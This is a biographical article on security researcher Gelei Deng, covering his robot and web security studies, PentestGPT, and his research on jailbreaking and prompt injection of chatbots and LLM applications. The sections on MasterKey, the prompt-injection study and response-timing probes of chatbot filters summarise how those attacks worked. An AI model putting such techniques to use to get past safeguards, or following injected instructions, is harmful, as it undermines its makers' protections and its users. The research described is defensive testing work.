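# Gelei Deng, security researcher at Nanyang Technological University

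## Education, posts and collaborators

Gelei Deng is a computer security researcher in Singapore. His best-known work is PentestGPT, an open-source tool that uses large language models (LLMs) for penetration testing. LLMs, such as the models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to written prompts. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the job into phases. The tester gathers information about the target, identifies its services and possible entry points, gains access, and then tries to obtain higher privileges or move on to other machines.

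Deng also studies language models as targets of attack. Since 2023 he has worked on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its maker has trained or set it to refuse. Before releasing a model, AI companies bring in outsiders for red teaming, which means testing a system by playing the adversary. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI describes asking its red teamers to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and stress-test the safety measures. On his home page (as of March 2026), Deng writes that he wants to use AI and automated systems to attack both AI and ordinary computer systems autonomously, so that security testing can scale.

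Deng came to this work from electrical engineering, after working on robots, web services and blockchain audits. Most of the dates below come from a CV he had online in May 2024.

| Dates | Place | Degree or post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 to September 2018 | Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) | Bachelor's degree in electrical engineering |
| January 2019 to July 2020 | Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) | Research engineer and penetration tester |
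| August 2020 to 2024 | Nanyang Technological University (NTU) | PhD in computer science |
| From October 2022 | Quantstamp | Senior audit engineer, later lead AI engineer |
| From January 2024 | OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Independent contractor |
| No dates given | NTU's Digital Trust Centre | "Research Assistant Professorship" |

### From circuits to security

Deng studied at SUTD on a full scholarship from Singapore's Ministry of Education, and in 2018 the university put him on an honour list of 12 students out of more than 400. His first research was on hardware for digital signal processing, at the SUTD-MIT International Design Center from 2016 to 2018. By his own account, he led the work there on one kind of digital filter. Two journal papers on these subjects followed in 2019, one about a filter that needs less chip area and power, the other about cheaper hardware for compressing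 images and video. Both are listed in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, under *Gelei Deng*.

Deng began working in security in his first job, at I2R, part of Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, where he carried out penetration tests and research for government agencies. His first two security papers, both with Huaqun Guo, appeared in 2019 and dealt with guessing passwords efficiently and protecting industrial networks from attackers who flood them with traffic. In 2020 he earned the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate, a hands-on qualification for penetration testers, with full marks according to his CV. He had therefore done penetration testing for about a year and a half, and held a qualification in it, some three years before he and his colleagues tried to automate parts of it with a language model.

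### The doctorate

Deng names Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu as his PhD advisers on his home page. Zhang was the formal supervisor. In his doctoral thesis, *Security Testing of Human-interactive Systems*, Deng (2024) thanks Zhang as supervisor and Liu as adviser, and only Zhang signed the supervisor's declaration. The thesis is made up of four studies, two on robots, one on web services and one on chatbots. For each study, Deng credits Zhang with guiding the direction of the research and revising the drafts, and Liu with supervising the research process.

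In the acknowledgements, Deng recalls that Zhang's group was small when they began and that the direction of its work was not yet clear. He credits Liu with helping him find and take up good work opportunities, which he does not name.

Zhang was an assistant professor when he signed the thesis. By August 2026 he was an associate professor at NTU with a named chair in computing, according to Singapore Management University's *PhD Dissertation Defense by NAY Myat Min*, a notice for a defense he helped examine. Liu is a full professor at NTU and executive director of its Cyber Security Research Centre, with more than 600 publications, according to SCAI's *LIU Yang* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site.

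The documents date Deng's PhD to 2024 but do not give the exact date. Deng signed the thesis's authorship statement on 26 December 2023 and its statement of originality on 29 December. Zhang signed on 26 January 2024. Deng still called himself a PhD candidate in his May 2024 CV, and the library record lists the thesis as deposited on 5 September 2024.

### Quantstamp, OpenAI and the post at NTU

In October 2022, a little over two years into his doctorate, Deng also began working at Quantstamp, a company that checks blockchain projects for security flaws. Much of this work involves smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money directly, so a mistake in the code can let a thief empty an account. In his CV, he reports finding more than 200 vulnerabilities in over 20 decentralised finance projects (financial services that run on such programs). He gives their total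 assets as more than 500 million but doesn't name a currency.

Deng's work at Quantstamp began as ordinary auditing. A biography from his PhD years on Podchaser, a podcast directory, describes him as a blockchain auditor who was turning to the security of language models. By May 2024 he was working at Quantstamp as an AI engineer and leading research on language models, including their use to audit smart contracts automatically. In January 2026 he gave his title as "Lead AI Engineer & Auditing Engineer" and said his work also included fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures.

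In his CV, Deng describes himself as an independent contractor in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network from January 2024, assessing the risks of the company's models and the output of models not yet public. He later described his contribution to two OpenAI systems, GPT-4o and Operator, as evaluation. In April 2026, PentestGPT's *Research Team* page had "OpenAI Red Team" after his name and listed him as a contributor to both systems, which could give the impression that he was on staff and helped build them.

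Deng lists a "Research Assistant Professorship" at NTU, with research at its Digital Trust Centre on language model security and red-teaming methods. He gives no dates for the post, but it is not on his May 2024 CV, so he likely started after that, and probably after his PhD.

No public NTU page seems to confirm the title or the dates. An April 2026 copy of the Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* page lists research engineers, research fellows and research scientists, but no research assistant professors, and Deng is not on it. It does list Kangjie Chen, a research fellow who works on red teaming and whom Deng thanks in his thesis as a fellow PhD student in the same group. Someone from Zhang's group has therefore joined the centre, and Deng may have done the same. Staff pages also go out of date and often omit people with joint or part-time posts, so his absence is only a reason for caution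 about the title. There is also no sign that he held an ordinary postdoctoral fellowship instead.

His paper bylines give some evidence of a continuing tie to NTU. The February 2026 paper on penetration testing lists NTU as his only affiliation, as do two papers from May 2026. Of the May papers, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI coding assistants take unauthorised steps while doing a harmless task, and *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether text planted in ordinary comments and reviews can mislead AI systems that operate a phone.

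A byline is weak evidence of employment, though. In February, Yi Liu, Deng's closest collaborator, was also listed under NTU, but the April PentestGPT team page and both May papers listed Yi Liu at Quantstamp. It is equally possible that Yi Liu changed jobs in between or that the February byline reflected where the work began. For Deng, the April page lists only the Quantstamp job and the OpenAI connection, and gives NTU as where he did his PhD. Most likely, he worked for Quantstamp as an engineer in the first half of 2026 and published his research from NTU. It is unclear whether NTU employed him and, if so, on what terms.

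### Collaborators

At the end of February 2026, dblp listed 36 journal and conference papers by Deng, excluding preprints. He is first author on eight of them. Yi Liu co-authored 17 of the 36, Tianwei Zhang 16 and Yuekang Li 15.

Yi Liu also worked on all 15 of Deng's papers with Yuekang Li, which are mostly about software testing and language models. Zhang worked on only five of these, and most of his other papers with Deng are about robots, self-driving vehicles and their sensors. Deng's papers thus come largely from two groups of collaborators, and he is the main link between them.

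Yi Liu (no source mentions a relation to Yang Liu) also took a PhD at NTU. He and Deng began working together before either of them worked on chatbots. In 2022 Yi Liu was first author of a paper on testing web APIs, the interfaces through which programs call web services, and Deng and Yuekang Li were among his co-authors. Deng led a second paper on the subject in 2023. Yi Liu later also joined Quantstamp to do AI research, and he is the corresponding author of both May 2026 papers.

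According to the authorship statement in his thesis, Deng wrote the drafts and ran all the experiments for the two robot studies and the web study. Yi Liu had no part in the robot studies and assisted with the experiments in the web study. Deng shared more of the work on the chatbot study, which is about automating jailbreaks. Yi Liu was its co-first author, helped write the manuscript and designed the evaluation method, while Zefeng Li helped with the experiments. That paper is usually credited to Deng, but by his own account he led it jointly. Deng's description of his own work would ordinarily call for some caution, but Zhang, who co-authored all four studies, signed a declaration that the thesis was Deng's work apart from the contributions acknowledged in the statement.

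Collaborators supplied skills that Deng lacked or needed more of. In the second robot study, Guowen Xu helped design the cryptographic defence and Yuan Zhou helped with the model checking, in which a computer searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a rule. For the web study, industrial partners provided realistic test environments and real vulnerabilities to look for.

Yuekang Li co-wrote the web study and the chatbot paper, and was the corresponding author of the web study. He is now a lecturer at the University of New South Wales, where he works on software security, fuzzing and AI red teaming. In his thesis, Deng thanks Li and Yi Liu for four years of close collaboration.

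Víctor Mayoral-Vilches came from outside this Singapore network. He has a PhD from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria and is chief scientist at Alias Robotics, a robot security company. He and Deng have written two papers together, PentestGPT and *ExploitFlow*, a preprint about modelling routes of attack on robots. Both first appeared in August 2023, with Martin Pinzger and Stefan Rass as co-authors. PentestGPT is not one of the four studies in the thesis, so there is no comparable statement of who did what on it. Deng is listed first, Yi Liu second and Mayoral-Vilches third. The PentestGPT site still lists Mayoral-Vilches as a core contributor, but his name is not on the February 2026 paper that introduced the tool's second version. Deng wrote that paper with Yi Liu, Yuekang Li, Zhang and four others.

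## Testing robots and web services for security flaws

Deng's thesis centers on the difficulty of testing robots, web services and chatbots, which he calls "human-interactive systems". They respond to people, their surroundings and one another, so their possible inputs are too numerous and unpredictable for the usual ways of testing software.

Fuzzing and formal verification are the most important of those usual methods here. There are so many possible inputs that a fuzzer picking them at random seldom hits the ones that matter. Fuzzers also mostly detect crashes, and a robot can fail without crashing, for instance by staying idle forever. In formal verification, a tester describes a system mathematically and checks that it can never break a stated rule. Large systems have too many possible states for a full check, and they change too quickly. Deng keeps both methods and adapts them to each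 kind of system.

The shared label fits loosely, since both robot studies deal with messages between robots and their controllers and hardly involve people. The studies share an approach, which is to narrow a huge system down to the part an attacker can influence and then search that part thoroughly.

### Teams with one compromised robot

Both robot studies examine the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used open-source software through which the parts of a robot, or several robots, exchange messages. A ROS program consists of processes called nodes, which publish messages to named channels called topics. Every node that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. The original ROS neither encrypts messages nor checks who sent them. Anyone can also upload software packages for others to use, without a security check. Deng therefore considers it realistic to assume that an attacker can take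 over one robot in a team.

Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may fail or send false information while the rest of the system cannot tell. Earlier work on Byzantine robots was mostly theoretical and treated each robot as a point with no body or particular job. In *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems* (2021), later a chapter of the thesis, Deng and four co-authors examined how much damage one Byzantine robot could do in working ROS software.

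They began by writing the robot team's rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. For example, the rule that a robot must always keep a safe distance dₛ from obstacles becomes □(d(t) ≥ dₛ), where d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t and □ means "always". Other rules cover speed, battery power, deadlines and how much of an area the robots must map. A computer can score any run by its robustness, the margin by which the robot kept a rule. For the distance rule, robustness is the smallest value of d(t) − dₛ during the run, so a negative score means the robot came too close.

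Next, they ran each job in a simulator and traced which nodes sent messages to which. They excluded messages that stay inside a single robot, since a compromised robot could forge only the others to mislead its teammates. There were six common kinds of these: position and speed, status, maps, expected rewards, tasks and paths.

In the last step, a fuzzer drops these messages, changes their values within the legal range, or replaces a map with an empty or completely filled one. After each change it reruns the simulation and computes the score. If a change lowers the score without breaking the rule, the fuzzer keeps the altered message and continues from there, so the search moves towards failure.

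Deng and his co-authors tried the method on five typical workloads taken from earlier research and existing ROS packages. They inspected the failures by hand and found three classes of attack. A compromised robot could distort how the team divides tasks, corrupt the map the robots build together, or alter orders it was supposed to pass on.

The navigation job is the simplest example. A central controller sends robots to a series of targets, giving each target to the nearest idle robot. The compromised robot falsely reports that it is idle and close to the target, so it receives every task and carries out none. In simulations with three to five robots, the team reached none of its targets. A robot that did nothing and sent no messages caused far less harm, lengthening the mission by 26.1% in a team of three and 11.5% in a team of five.

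| Workload | What the compromised robot falsifies | Effect in simulation | Effect on physical robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation with a central controller | Position and status | No targets reached | No targets reached |
| Exploration with a central controller | Status | 30.8% to 55.5% longer | 27.7% longer |
| Exploration with a central controller | Map | Job fails | Job fails |
| Exploration in which robots bid for areas | Bids | Job fails | Job fails |
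| Exploration in which robots bid for areas | Map | Robots finish, but their maps cannot be merged | Same |
| Exploration in which robots merge maps when they meet | Part of the map | Longer, and maps do not merge correctly | Not tested |
| Swarm moving into formation | Orders passed on | Wrong formation | Not tested |

The physical tests used three small wheeled robots in a 2.5 by 5 metre maze. The results broadly matched the simulations, which is good evidence that the attacks do not depend on a quirk of the simulator.

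The total failures depend, however, on how readily the software accepts what a robot reports. Deng suggests checking reports against physical limits. For example, a robot cannot have moved further between two reports than its top speed allows. He points out that an attacker who knew the rule could stay within it. Having robots verify information with their neighbours requires many well-connected robots. In the navigation job, a controller that took back unfinished tasks after a time limit would presumably also have reduced the damage.

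### Secure ROS2

Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, designed its successor, ROS2, partly to add the security that ROS lacked. The security module, Secure ROS2, encrypts messages, checks identities and limits what each robot may do. The system's owner gives every robot a signed permission file listing the topics it may publish or subscribe to. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues examined whether a compromised robot could get around those limits.

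ROS2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, far too many to model in full. The researchers built a 1,283-node graph of the code that handles communication. They removed the parts that only check for errors, leaving 89 nodes, and picked out 23 key functions by hand. They used these functions to write a formal model of how the owner, the robots' nodes and the underlying network software interact.

They also drew up six rules from ROS2's official threat document. One rule is that the publishing permissions in force for a robot must always match those the owner has set. The researchers then used a model checker to search the model of a sample project, with two nodes and two topics, for sequences of events that break a rule. They aimed to find real violations but did not claim to find all of them, so a clean result would not have proved Secure ROS2 safe. They also noticed by hand that the size and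 timing of encrypted packets can reveal which robots receive the same message, a leak the model could not capture.

The study reports four vulnerabilities, present in all three ROS2 versions that the researchers examined:

- Old permission files remain valid after the owner replaces them.
- New permissions take effect only when a robot restarts part of its software, which a compromised robot can avoid doing.
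- Default settings leave some message data unencrypted, so an attacker can work out which robots communicate with each other.
- Permission files in official sample projects contain more information about other robots than a robot needs.

The first two flaws are the most important new findings, and both mean that an owner cannot reliably take back a permission. Other developers had already reported the third, and a patch existed but was not yet in the main version of ROS2. The researchers set the fourth aside because owners can avoid it by writing their permission files more carefully.

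The attacks could have physical consequences. In a simulated airport, a compromised cleaning robot kept access to the doors of areas it had left and shut them on other robots. In a test with three physical robots doing a warehouse job, false position messages made one run into walls and other robots. When the researchers switched on its obstacle avoidance, the robot stopped working instead.

As a general remedy, Deng and colleagues proposed private broadcast encryption, an existing technique for sending a message to chosen recipients without revealing who they are. The sender encrypts the message once with a fresh key, then encrypts a copy of that key for each permitted recipient. Each robot has a secret number α and publishes g^α, where g is a fixed element of a mathematical group. The sender picks a random number t, sends g^t and labels each copy with a hash (a short digital fingerprint)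 of g^(tα) so that its recipient can find it. The recipient can compute the label from g^t and its own α, but an outsider cannot tell whose copy is whose because g^(tα) is hard to compute without knowing t or α. The sender also signs the whole message, and recipients discard anything from a sender who is not on their list.

With this change, the honest robots enforce permissions instead of the suspect one. Once the owner withdraws a robot's access, the others stop encrypting messages for it and ignore what it sends, even if it has kept old files. But the honest robots still have to receive the owner's update, so an unreliable network would remain a weakness.

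The defence adds about 4 milliseconds to each message, according to Deng, who argues that this is negligible because network delays in cloud-based robotics can run to seconds. That is reasonable for a robot waiting for orders from a distant server, but less so at the highest rate he tested, 100 messages a second, where messages arrive 10 milliseconds apart. The delay also adds up when messages pass through several nodes. The load on the robots' processors may matter more in practice. It rose from 42.5% to 62.9% in a navigation job and from 45.2% to 72.3% in an exploration job. Deng considers this acceptable for ordinary commercial robots but expects problems on very small ones. The defence also does not stop a compromised robot from flooding the system with messages.

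Open Robotics acknowledged the findings, and ROS2 developers contacted the group about fixes in December 2021. In February 2022, the GitHub account victomteng1997 (2022), which also hosts the project's code, posted a demonstration for the developers to reproduce. A project member with the username vmayoral, probably Deng's later co-author Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, replied that he was looking at it.

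By July 2022 the test version of ROS2 included instructions for revoking certificates, as Deng's group had suggested. Deng and colleagues call this an implemented mitigation in their paper's abstract, but explain in the body that the method was manual and that a complete, automatic one did not yet exist. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security*, a guide to a stable release, also covers lists of revoked certificates, which block a certificate before it expires. It is unclear whether Deng's report led to that feature.

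Other researchers have since found more ways around ROS2's protections. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Xia, Gao and Shi devised attacks that gain extra privileges or leak information when several parties share a system. Sakib, Brady and colleagues (2025) used a tampered software package to steal newly created Secure ROS2 credentials on a self-driving test vehicle.

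### Web services

In the thesis's third study, Deng and his co-authors examined 609 known vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs, a common type of web API for creating, reading, changing and deleting data. They found that 499 of the vulnerabilities, or 82%, took more than one operation to trigger. For example, an attacker might have to log in, create a group and then edit a profile. The two widely used security scanners the team considered tested one operation at a time and so missed such flaws.

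Their tool, NAUTILUS (2023), adds notes to the service's own machine-readable description. The notes record which operations must come first and where the right input values come from. NAUTILUS first explores the service, corrects its notes according to the responses, and then tries attacks within the sequences of operations that worked. It can write the notes itself, and a person who knows the service can add to them, which took Deng's testers about a minute per address in the interface.

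On six test services, NAUTILUS found on average 141% more vulnerabilities than four existing tools and successfully used 104% more operations. One of the four was Morest, from Deng's 2022 paper with Yi Liu. Averaged over the six services, about a quarter of NAUTILUS's reports were false alarms, a rate similar to that of the other tools. In a separate test on 50 known vulnerabilities, NAUTILUS found 35, or 70%, while the others averaged 39.5%.

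These comparisons used only automatically generated notes, so they provide little evidence about the value of human help. The tests on nine real services provide more. NAUTILUS found 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities in those services, and seven of them required notes from a person. The seven included all three flaws found in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and one in Atlassian's Confluence that let an attacker run code remotely, so human knowledge mattered most for the best-known targets. The thesis gives conflicting figures for how many of the flaws vendors confirmed (23 or 21) and how many official vulnerability identifiers were assigned (12 or 10).

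### Sensor spoofing after 2023

Deng kept working on robots after he took up language models, but shifted his focus from false messages to false sensor data. In a sensor-spoofing attack, the attacker feeds a robot misleading signals, such as a fake satellite position, so that it misjudges its location or surroundings. Deng had left such attacks out of the 2021 study because he thought they were easier to detect. By 2023 he had co-authored a survey of them, and two papers on defences followed in 2024 at CCS, a leading security conference. PhyScout detects spoofing by checking whether sensor data is consistent across space and time, and VisionGuard protects the visual perception of self-driving vehicles.

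Two papers from 2025 deal with how robots navigate using cameras. One uses visual odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from camera images, to detect attacks on its perception. The other, which Deng lists on his home page, is *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*. It covers spoofing attacks on simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it.

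Deng's role in this work was smaller than in the thesis studies. In dblp, Yuan Xu is first author of the survey, PhyScout and the visual odometry paper, and Xingshuo Han is first author of VisionGuard. Deng's last first-author robotics paper listed there is the 2022 study of Secure ROS2.

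## Testing the safeguards of language models

Deng turned to language models in 2023, when he and his colleagues posted three preprints. In May they measured how well existing jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT. In June they tested commercial LLM applications for prompt injection, in which an application reads hidden instructions and follows them against the wishes of its user or maker. In July they described a system that wrote jailbreaks automatically, and tried it on several chatbots. Deng and his regular collaborator Yi Liu are the first two names on all three papers.

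Much of the approach came from web testing. In his thesis, Deng calls chatbots "an emerging category of web applications". An outside tester cannot see the model or its filters, so the tester sends the chatbot inputs and studies the replies, much as NAUTILUS did with web services. The thesis also borrows from web security the idea that the time a service takes to answer can reveal something about what happens inside it, even when it gives no useful error message. Deng also sees a use for unmodified web testing methods, because the web pages and interfaces around a chatbot can have ordinary flaws.

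### Known jailbreaks on ChatGPT

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (May 2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website. Nearly all of them used some kind of pretence to make the request. The researchers also wrote 40 questions, five on each of eight topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They tested every question with every prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, five times on each model, and judged the answers by hand. The 31,200 queries cost about $400.

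The paper's text reports a jailbreak rate of 87.2% for GPT-4, but its tables show that this was GPT-3.5's rate and that GPT-4's was 74.6%. Both figures also overstate jailbreaking, because ChatGPT answered every question on two of the eight topics (political campaigning and high-risk government decisions) without a jailbreak. Excluding those topics, the rates fall to 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4.

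Leaving them out also makes the effect of the jailbreaks clearer. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the remaining questions without a jailbreak, it gave a prohibited answer in only 8 of 150 attempts, or about 5%. Its safeguards therefore worked fairly well against plain requests but badly against jailbreak prompts copied from a website. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on harmful content such as hate and harassment, where jailbreaks worked 45.2% of the time, down from 73.4%.

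The prompts also changed quickly. One version of a popular jailbreak succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while a version dated nine days later succeeded in all 200. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI had learned to block the older version, and conclude that attacking a model is much easier than protecting it.

They also compared how firmly ChatGPT blocked each topic with the penalties in US law, but this is the weakest part of the study. They acknowledge they are not legal experts, and their example of a law on harmful content, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, mainly shields websites from liability for what users post.

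The paper does not mention telling OpenAI about the results. The researchers published the prompts they had collected, which were already public.

### Prompt injection in commercial applications

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, June 2023) examined products built on language models, such as writing assistants and business tools, rather than the chatbot itself. The researchers first tried existing techniques on ten applications and had partial success with only two. They then built their own tool and tested it on 36 applications, including the first ten. Of these, 31 (86.1%) followed the researchers' instructions in at least one of five tests. The tests included getting an application to reveal the instructions its maker had given the model and to do unrelated work, such as writing code.

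The attacker in these tests was always a user of the application, so most of the harm would fall on its maker. A competitor could copy a product from its instructions, or a user could use a language model at the maker's expense. The researchers estimated that Parea, a free tool that improves users' prompts, could lose up to $259.20 a day if an attacker kept it busy at full speed around the clock.

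The researchers reported their findings to the makers, and ten confirmed them. Three, Notion, Parea and Writesonic, agreed to be named in the paper. Parea thanked the researchers and said it was "aware of and addressing prompt injection vulnerabilities". Another company said it planned to add protection soon and asked what the researchers had learned.

The researchers checked the leaked instructions with the makers, because a model may invent instructions when a user asks for them, and an outsider can't tell these from the real ones. Confirmation matters less for the other tests. If a marketing tool writes a computer program on request, the injection has worked, whether or not the maker replies.

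Five applications withstood the tool, apparently because their ordinary design happened to protect them. Three used models specialised for a narrow task, one put the model's output through several further steps, and one combined a language model with a speech model. Some attacks in the first round had also failed because the application accepted only certain formats or treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse.

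Deliberate defences did less well. The researchers tried six that developers were already using, including marking off the user's text, warning the model about it, and having a second model look for attacks. Their tool got past all six. They give no success rates for these trials, so it's impossible to say which defence came closest to working.

### MasterKey

The July preprint by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), first called "Jailbreaker", appeared in 2024 as *MASTERKEY* at NDSS, a leading security conference. They again started with known jailbreaks, this time 85 of them, and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. About 21% of attempts worked on GPT-3.5, 7% on GPT-4, and fewer than 1% on Bard and Bing Chat.

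These rates are far below those in the May study. On the four topics the two studies roughly share (illegal activity, harmful content, privacy and adult content), the May rates were 82.6% for GPT-3.5 and 63.6% for GPT-4. Deng and colleagues took some of their prompts from the May study and say they judged success the same way, so OpenAI had probably strengthened its safeguards between the studies. If so, a jailbreak rate can go out of date within months, even if the model's name doesn't change.

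The newer figures also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The percentages correspond to 1,700 attempts for each topic and chatbot, but the design described in the paper would produce 4,250. If 4,250 is right, the true rates were even lower.

The researchers then trained an open-source model, Vicuna, to write new versions of known jailbreaks. They produced ten versions of each of the 85 prompts and tested them with 20 prohibited questions. For comparison, they had other models, including GPT-4, do the same. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the four topics.

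| Chatbot | Known prompts | Versions written by GPT-4 | Versions written by MasterKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Average | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-3.5 raises the average considerably. The results for Bard and Bing Chat are the most important, since almost everything else had failed against them. In a small additional test on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, 6.45% of attempts with translated prompts succeeded.

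MasterKey's prompts were three times as effective as the known prompts and a little under twice as effective as the versions GPT-4 wrote, which were the best of the model-written alternatives. NTU Singapore (2023) mistakenly said in its press release that they were three times more effective than prompts generated by language models, and Malay Mail (2024) reported much the same.

The study counted a success whenever the chatbot tried to answer a prohibited question, and the researchers did not check whether the answer was correct. The rates therefore measure how often safeguards failed to produce a refusal, not how dangerous the answers were.

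The study also examined the safeguards by timing responses, an idea from web security. The response times suggested that Bard and Bing Chat checked their answers while writing them but did not check incoming questions. For example, when a prohibited request came first, Bard ended its reply after 1.3 seconds instead of the usual 10.5. Deng and colleagues conceded that their description may not match the real design exactly. They recommended that companies also screen incoming questions, train models to resist harmful requests more firmly, and test their safeguards automatically.

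In the NTU Singapore release, Deng argued that manual testing is laborious and may miss vulnerabilities, whereas automation "can ensure comprehensive coverage". Automated testing did expose weaknesses in Bard and Bing Chat that a large collection of existing prompts had almost entirely missed. But the system worked from a limited set of known jailbreaks and the researchers asked only 20 questions, so the results don't support the claim of comprehensive coverage.

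Deng and colleagues told the companies about the jailbreaks, said they were working with them on defences, and held back their full set of prompts. The paper, the press release and the Malay Mail report quote no reply from a company. In that report, Yi Liu says he hopes the government will use the technique to test commercial applications.

All these figures are out of date, because Google and Microsoft have since renamed Bard and Bing Chat and replaced the models behind them. Deng has continued to study jailbreaks. He was first author of PANDORA, which describes attacks on customised versions of ChatGPT through the documents they look up. It won a distinguished paper award at the AISCC workshop in February 2024. The database dblp also lists him as a co-author of a 2024 preprint on jailbreaking models that read images, and of TombRaider, a jailbreak paper at a major language-processing conference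 in 2025.

### Work on defences

In the May 2023 study, Liu and colleagues had named three places to put a defence. A company can retrain the model itself, screen prompts before they reach it, or check answers before the user sees them. Deng's later work on defence largely follows this outline. He was not first author of any of the four main papers listed in dblp:

| Year | Paper | Subject | Deng's place among the authors |
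| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* | Comparing attacks with defences | Third of five |
| 2024 | *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* | Screening prompts | Fifth of seven |
| 2025 | *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* | Training the model to reason about safety | Second of five |
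| 2025 | *RSafe* | Training a separate filter to reason about safety | Sixth of nine |

The first paper addresses a problem that the 2023 studies had made clear. A success rate means little by itself when each study uses different prompts and questions and tests the models at a different time. To learn which defence is better, researchers have to run the same attacks against each one.

A useful detector of toxic prompts has to catch them without blocking many harmless ones, so it must be tested on both. The 2023 studies counted only successful attacks, and a chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on that measure. A detector also has to be fast and use little computing power, because it runs on every message.

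The two 2025 papers describe models trained to reason about whether a request is safe before it is answered or refused. In the first paper, the model that talks to the user does this reasoning. In RSafe, a separate filter does it, so a company could add or update the protection without retraining its main model.

Most of the jailbreaks in the May 2023 study disguised a prohibited request as something else. A filter that looks for particular words or known prompts can easily miss a new disguise, while a model that identifies the underlying request is more likely to detect it. This approach also fits Deng's call, in his thesis, for future work on AI-driven defences that adapt as attackers change their methods.

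Reasoning takes extra time and computing power, however, because the model has to generate more text before it can answer. A filter that is itself a language model may also be vulnerable to the attacks it is meant to stop. In the June 2023 study, Liu and colleagues got past six defences, one of which used a second model to look for attacks. That model had only been given instructions, whereas RSafe trains a filter for the job, so the earlier result doesn't show that RSafe would fail in the same way.

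### Add-on skills for agents

More recently, Deng's work on safeguards has expanded to agents, language models that run tools and choose their next step in a loop, with little or no human direction. Users can extend some agents with "skills", packages of instructions for particular tasks. In January 2026, Yi Liu, Deng and six others posted *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a large-scale study of security vulnerabilities in skills. Deng is the sixth of the eight authors.

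With both skills and the applications in the June 2023 study, a language model may follow instructions that it should not trust. In the study, the attacker was the user and the application's maker suffered most of the harm, whereas a skill's author can attack the person who installs it. The harm can also be greater, since an agent may have access to the user's files and accounts.

In 2025 Deng also co-authored a paper on a related problem, detecting malicious configuration files in the online repositories where developers share AI models. Another 2025 preprint, CREST-Search, is about red teaming for language models that search the web. Its second author is Kangjie Chen of NTU's Digital Trust Centre.

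### Red teaming for OpenAI

Deng has also done red teaming for OpenAI, which by his own account covered the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. He does not say which risks he tested for, what he found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

GPT-4o and Operator both came out after his contract began, so they fit its dates. DALL-E 3 is harder to fit because OpenAI released it in autumn 2023, a few months before the contract began. He may have tested it after its release or under an earlier arrangement. The PentestGPT team page doesn't list it.

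## PentestGPT and the use of language models as attackers

Deng's best-known work uses language models to carry out attacks, whereas the jailbreak studies treated them as the target. He first wrote about AI as an attacker's tool in 2021, in a ten-author survey of the threat to companies and other organisations, on which he was fifth author.

### The 2021 survey and ExploitFlow

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, searched the research literature for ways AI could help an attacker, then asked 22 experts to rate them. Half of the experts worked at universities and half in companies or government agencies. They scored each use of AI for the harm it could do (H), its advantage over methods without AI (P, for profit), how easily an attacker could achieve it (A) and how easily a defender could defeat it (D). The researchers combined the scores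 into a single measure of threat:

T = H × ½(P + A) / D

An attack therefore ranks high if it is damaging, attractive to attackers and hard to stop. Impersonation, for example with a faked voice or face, came first. Spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim) and the theft of AI models came next. The researchers put the margin of error at about 20%, so the exact order deserves little weight. Several of the experts also came from the researchers' own institutions, including NTU.

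Mirsky and colleagues listed automated penetration testing among the defensive techniques that attackers could adopt. They also thought malicious software was unlikely to navigate a system as complex as an organisation's network on its own in the near future. Less than five years later, Deng and a different team reported an agent that took over four of the five machines in a practice network.

ExploitFlow connects Deng's robot research with PentestGPT. In *ExploitFlow, cyber security exploitation routes for Game Theory and AI research*, Mayoral Vilches, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe a software library that chains attack steps together and records the target's state after each one. They argue that defenders should attack robots to find the flaws before attackers do, and that there are too few specialists to do this by hand.

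They tried the library on a simulated network of four robot systems, with a robot arm as the target. A program learned by trial and error, gaining 100 points for a successful attack and losing 100 for a failed one. It also lost at least 10 points for each scan of the network. The learning program scored 100, while a human expert's script scored 8 and a program that tried every combination scored −2,680.

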